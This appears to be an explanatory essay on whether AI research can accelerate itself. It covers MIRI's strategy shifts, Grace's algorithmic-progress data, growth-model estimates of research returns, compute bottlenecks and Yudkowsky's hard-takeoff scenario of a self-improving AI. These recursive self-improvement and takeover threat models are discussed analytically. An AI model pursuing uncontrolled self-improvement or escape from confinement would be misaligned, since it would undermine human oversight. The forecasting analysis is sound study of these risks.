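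Machine learning, the field that produced today's AI systems, looked the least promising. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a common pattern in which easy early gains give way to steadily diminishing returns. Percentage accuracy is a misleading scale, though, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. Grace also quoted an email from another computer scientist, Yann LeCun, about an image-recognition contest in October 2012 in which Geoffrey Hinton's team reached an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. That result, which began the rapid growth of deep learning, appears in Grace's data only as an anecdote.

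In the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a commenter guessed that Grace had chosen the fields largely because their data were easy to get, "so as to start under the streetlight". Grace had herself warned that easily measured qualities probably improve faster than the ones people care about, and that many of her estimates were therefore optimistic.

A later reader objected that most of these fields resemble AI only weakly. In them, hundreds of specialists refine solutions to fixed problems such as factoring, whereas progress towards general intelligence may depend on a few people finding simple new designs. Hinton's success only partly supports this objection because, according to LeCun, Hinton's team used an old method, a very efficient program for graphics chips and eight months of trying tricks.

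### Does hardware drive the algorithms?

Hanson saw a draft of Grace's study on the mailing list for Yudkowsky's problem and was puzzled that hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he pointed out that huge companies develop chips, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another. He suggested that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but need faster computers to explore them, or that they may already know better algorithms that are worth using only on larger machines.

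If Hanson was right, an AI that rewrote its own software would soon need more hardware to keep improving. He concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains. His explanation fits LeCun's account of an old method that succeeded on new chips. But similar growth rates in a few selected fields are weak evidence of a common cause, especially when the rates may differ by a factor of two.

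Hanson also suggested a test of the idea. Single processors had almost stopped getting faster, so if it was right, algorithms that run on one processor should improve more slowly, while those that use many processors at once should keep improving at the same rate. Grace had not divided her data this way.

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

MIRI decided to turn away from strategic research between January and March 2013, after spending dozens of hours on planning and consulting more than 20 outside advisers. It had not yet published either Yudkowsky's report or Grace's, so disappointing results can't explain the decision.

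MIRI explained that good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. MIRI also believed it had an advantage in Friendly AI research, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory. Mathematics also attracts academic attention more easily, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of a new result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

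These reasons are about what MIRI could do well. It still thought high-quality strategic research was very valuable, and Carl Shulman was due to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. The argument from academic attention seems the weakest, since the problems mathematicians enjoy may not be the ones that matter most.

Muehlhauser gave a better version of it later that year, in a comment on why he had helped "flip" MIRI to technical research. He expected technical problems to attract exceptionally able young people, some of whom would then turn to strategy. His example was Christiano, who came to the subject through an interest in using cryptography to confine an AI, and became a good strategist after more than 200 hours of conversation with Shulman. Muehlhauser also thought that people could answer some strategic questions, such as how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than any other general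 AI, only by trying to build a Friendly AI. He added that if general AI came surprisingly soon, "say in 20 years", MIRI and its allies might have to build a friendly one themselves.

By February 2014 Muehlhauser also had a year's experience of how little strategic research could establish. An interview about the future of Moore's Law, for example, had changed MIRI's views only slightly. In his review for MIRI, he warned that it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question, meaning evidence that is twice as likely if one answer is true as if the other is. Someone who started out 50% confident in an answer would end at 67%, and would need three such updates, or 30 theses, to get close to 90%. Muehlhauser concluded that the field needed more researchers and should try harder, because so much was at stake. But the same estimate is also a good reason for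 a small institute with other work to do to spend its money elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's open problem had not attracted much outside help either. His report had made Grace's study possible, but MIRI still had to commission it. Muehlhauser noted that such effects usually take several years to appear, so ten months was too short a test. For 2014 he planned to describe research projects that graduate students could take on. He also planned to publish at least four interviews a month, since each took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for a long analysis. He now thought that expository research was usually worth more per hour than new strategic research, although MIRI had decided a year earlier to do little of it.

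Muehlhauser completed the change in June, in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). MIRI would finish a few pending strategic projects and then leave most of that work to FHI, and to newer institutes in Cambridge and at MIT if they hired researchers. Its workshops had made good progress on Friendly AI, and AI researchers had begun to ask what technical work they could do. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus. The test showed that MIRI could make progress in mathematics, but it did not show what the same money would have achieved in strategic research.

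Muehlhauser announced on 6 May 2015, in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Nate Soares, a MIRI research fellow, succeeded him on 1 June. Soares kept to the direction Muehlhauser had set, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### AI Impacts

Some of the forecasting work continued in AI Impacts, a project Grace and Christiano founded in 2014 to study how human-level AI is likely to arrive and what effects it will have. A donor gave MIRI money to improve the project's website, and MIRI helped them move it to a better platform (MIRI, *An improved "AI Impacts" website*, 2015). Grace was then working part-time at MIRI, which still houses the project.

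AI Impacts took over several of MIRI's questions, including when human-level AI will arrive, how fast progress will be at that point and how much hardware such AI needs. Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, explained that the project would break large questions into smaller ones. For example, to judge whether AI will pass the human level in a sudden spurt, it would ask whether AI software often progresses suddenly, then when technology in general does, and then why explosives progressed suddenly with the arrival of nuclear weapons. In 2020, AI Impacts reported ten events in the history of technology, including nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These cases show that large jumps are possible, but not how common they are, because AI Impacts looked for dramatic cases.

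The project also analysed AI predictions that MIRI had gathered, but it added little on the returns to research. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats Grace's estimate of 50–100% "with low confidence", and nobody has updated its figures since.

AI Impacts is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The equivalent date for machines being able to take over every human occupation was 2116, even though a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes these surveys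 among the major ones in the field, but warns that a question's wording can change the answers substantially and that optimistic researchers may be overrepresented. Because the dates vary so much between years and wordings, they are better evidence of what researchers believe than of how AI will develop.

AI Impacts has always been small. Its first grants, in 2015, included $8,700 from FHI. By July 2022 it had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Harlan Stewart and Grace reported on LessWrong that its full-time staff grew from two to seven in 2022, but AI Impacts now lists Grace as its only researcher. In October 2025 she wrote on the *AI Impacts blog* that results from a 2024 survey were "coming soon". That post was still the blog's latest in May 2026.

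MIRI returned to policy and strategy in January 2024, having concluded that technical research was extremely unlikely to make AI safe in time. It now put policy and public communication first, and its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It also set up a team to study how governments could enforce such an agreement and check that others were complying. In April 2024, Oxford closed FHI, to which MIRI had left most of its strategic research ten years earlier.

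## What has been learned since about the returns?

Grace had measured how quickly algorithms improve, but rarely how much research each improvement took. Researchers have since tried to estimate this, using a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The model reduces much of Yudkowsky's question to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI takes over the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Most estimates are close to 1, with wide ranges.

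### From k to r

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same performance takes half as much computing. In Jones's model, A grows at the rate

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β).

Here L is research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. This equation adds research input to the knowledge equation from Sandberg's review, and Sandberg's φ equals 1 − β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, define r as λ/β. When input and efficiency both grow exponentially, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of input, which gives a quick way to estimate it.

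While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AIs that can do research, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take just over three years and the infinite series adds up to about 4.6 years. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, and ten doublings take more than 12 years. If λ is 0.3 instead, the doublings at r = 1.2 shorten more slowly, and the infinite series adds up to almost 15 years.

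In this model r corresponds to k, with improvement counted in doublings: one doubling of software doubles the research input, which eventually produces r more doublings. The correspondence is loose below the threshold. A constant k below 1 gives a finite total, but at r = 0.8 and λ = 1 efficiency keeps growing without limit, roughly as the fourth power of time. The value of r also doesn't account for delay, which mattered so much in Fermi's pile, and in this model the constant c sets the pace.

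As in the Moore's Law example, the infinity is an artefact of the equation. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, and it treats having better researchers as equivalent to having more of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this equivalence implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky is unlikely to have accepted the equivalence, because he ranked quality above quantity.

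### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues that steady progress takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. So β is positive, and human research runs into diminishing returns. That alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because r can exceed 1 if β is smaller than λ.

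Bloom's team dropped many cases because they couldn't measure the research input. For example, work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and they didn't know how to add it up. Research input is also hard to measure in software. For chess, one could count the people who write the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing AI. The narrower count usually grows much faster in a young field, which lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect.

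Their most detailed software case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. From 2013 to 2024 they tracked how much less computing it needed to reach the same strength, including a jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Their estimate of r is 0.83. Other kinds of software did better, and *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, summarises their results as about 1.25. Tadepalli sets the chess figure beside later ones, including two that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025:

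| Source | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

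Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. This field is the most relevant, but the range covers years when the computing power available to researchers was also growing rapidly.

Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for that. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduced it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 to get 1.2, assuming that returns worsen as software nears its limits.

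Several of these steps are large enough to move r across the threshold. Without the first doubling, for instance, the same corrections give an r of about 0.6. The doubling is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Daniel Eth and Davidson had earlier put r between 1 and 4. Their case for an explosion depends heavily on counting gains in capability as well as savings in computing.

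Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do hold up the research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and provide no extra labour.

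Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed for a given performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the main efficiency data in April 2024, so the periods don't match.

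For capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the threshold. This estimate depends on the assumption that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work humans still do. Tadepalli inferred the 60% from the lengths of 96 METR tasks, which may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory.

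Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the data are too poor. The more useful result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Experiments and scale

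If the hardware is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers must share the same machines for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when this matters. If researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If they can't, extra researchers soon add almost nothing. Growth then accelerates only if β is negative, meaning improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

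Whitfill and Wu tested which case applies by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and a value above 1 means that labour and computing can largely replace each other. But models had also grown, so an experiment near the size of the best models had become more expensive relative to salaries. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

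These results come from only 27 observations, and the data aren't enough to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their second model, even though it is one of the two inputs they were trying to compare.

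AI researchers seem less worried about limits on experiments. In interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, they guessed that they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. But they were guessing about a modest cut, whereas an explosion would require thousands of times more thinking on the same machines.

Scale could be a bottleneck in another way, if the best algorithms help only on large computers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) described this effect as negligible, and its estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 became a standard figure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from small language models and measuring how much more computing the models needed. Together, the innovations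 they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

They found that most of the missing gain depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than the older LSTM network to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explained 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest network had 29 million parameters.

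This supports Hanson's 2013 suggestion that algorithms improve because hardware does, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. A laboratory that already has enormous computers could benefit from another invention like the transformer without buying more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the gain available at a fixed computing budget may be larger when that budget is larger. It remains unclear whether anyone can keep finding such inventions once the computers stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to ever larger scales because they expected ever larger computers, and would look for different ones if they didn't.

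### AI research done by AI

AI has begun to help improve AI. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues collected more recent figures from the companies. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

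These figures show AI supplying much more of the research input, the L in Jones's equation. They provide little evidence about r, because eight times as much code does not necessarily produce eight times as much progress.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to estimating k. They ask how much better the next generation of models becomes when the current one improves by one unit, measuring improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put r at 1 because efficiency and research input had both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points would therefore have to double research productivity, which means each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

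The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after an improvement of about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9% per point, so each doubling of efficiency has brought a little over half of the next one, which puts Yudkowsky's k between 0.5 and 0.6. Even that estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

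But k has probably been rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. The result is also very sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate from 2026 in which efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research input still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and k about 1.2, enough for an explosion. The calculation is good evidence that AI already contributes substantially to its own improvement, but weak evidence about whether the loop is above the threshold for an explosion.

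### Yudkowsky's expectations

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than additional or faster hardware. So far hardware has contributed more. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computing used for language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude in roughly a decade, while the standard estimate of the gain from better algorithms is a little over four. Much of that gain depended on the growth in computing. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that redesigns itself, so progress by human researchers is only an indirect test of his view. Still, he had not expected algorithms to depend so heavily on hardware.

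AI projects have been able to use one another's improvements, which they could not do in Yudkowsky's local scenario. Companies worldwide adopted the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues could build a typical modern model from a handful of standard parts. A company can still keep a lead through secrecy, and much about the later stages of training remains unpublished. But its rivals could use most of those secrets if they learned them, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely than Yudkowsky thought.

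He also expected a self-improving system either to stall or to break through. Instead, AI has sped up its own development for several years without doing either. Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, a growth spurt that ends when AI runs into something it can't improve. For example, if two training steps each use half of the computing and AI can speed up only one of them, the total gain can't exceed a factor of two.

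Davidson and Houlden also forecast an acceleration that fades. They consider an AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast, and assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. On their central assumptions, r drops below 1 after six or seven doublings. They give a 60% chance that such an AI would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They contrast this with Yudkowsky's "months or years, or days or seconds". But their model extends smooth trends, so it can't represent the sudden discovery of a much better kind of AI, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind. Nobody has observed a system whose k is clearly above 1, so his claim about what happens past the threshold remains untested.

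Protein structure prediction also featured in Yudkowsky's hard-takeoff scenario. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods. Human researchers had designed it for this task, and it could not improve itself. Yudkowsky was right that AI would solve the problem, and the LessWrong reader who feared that its worst cases would slow an AI down was too pessimistic. But researchers solved it without an intelligence explosion, and six years later nobody has used the solution to build the molecular factories that were the next step in his scenario.
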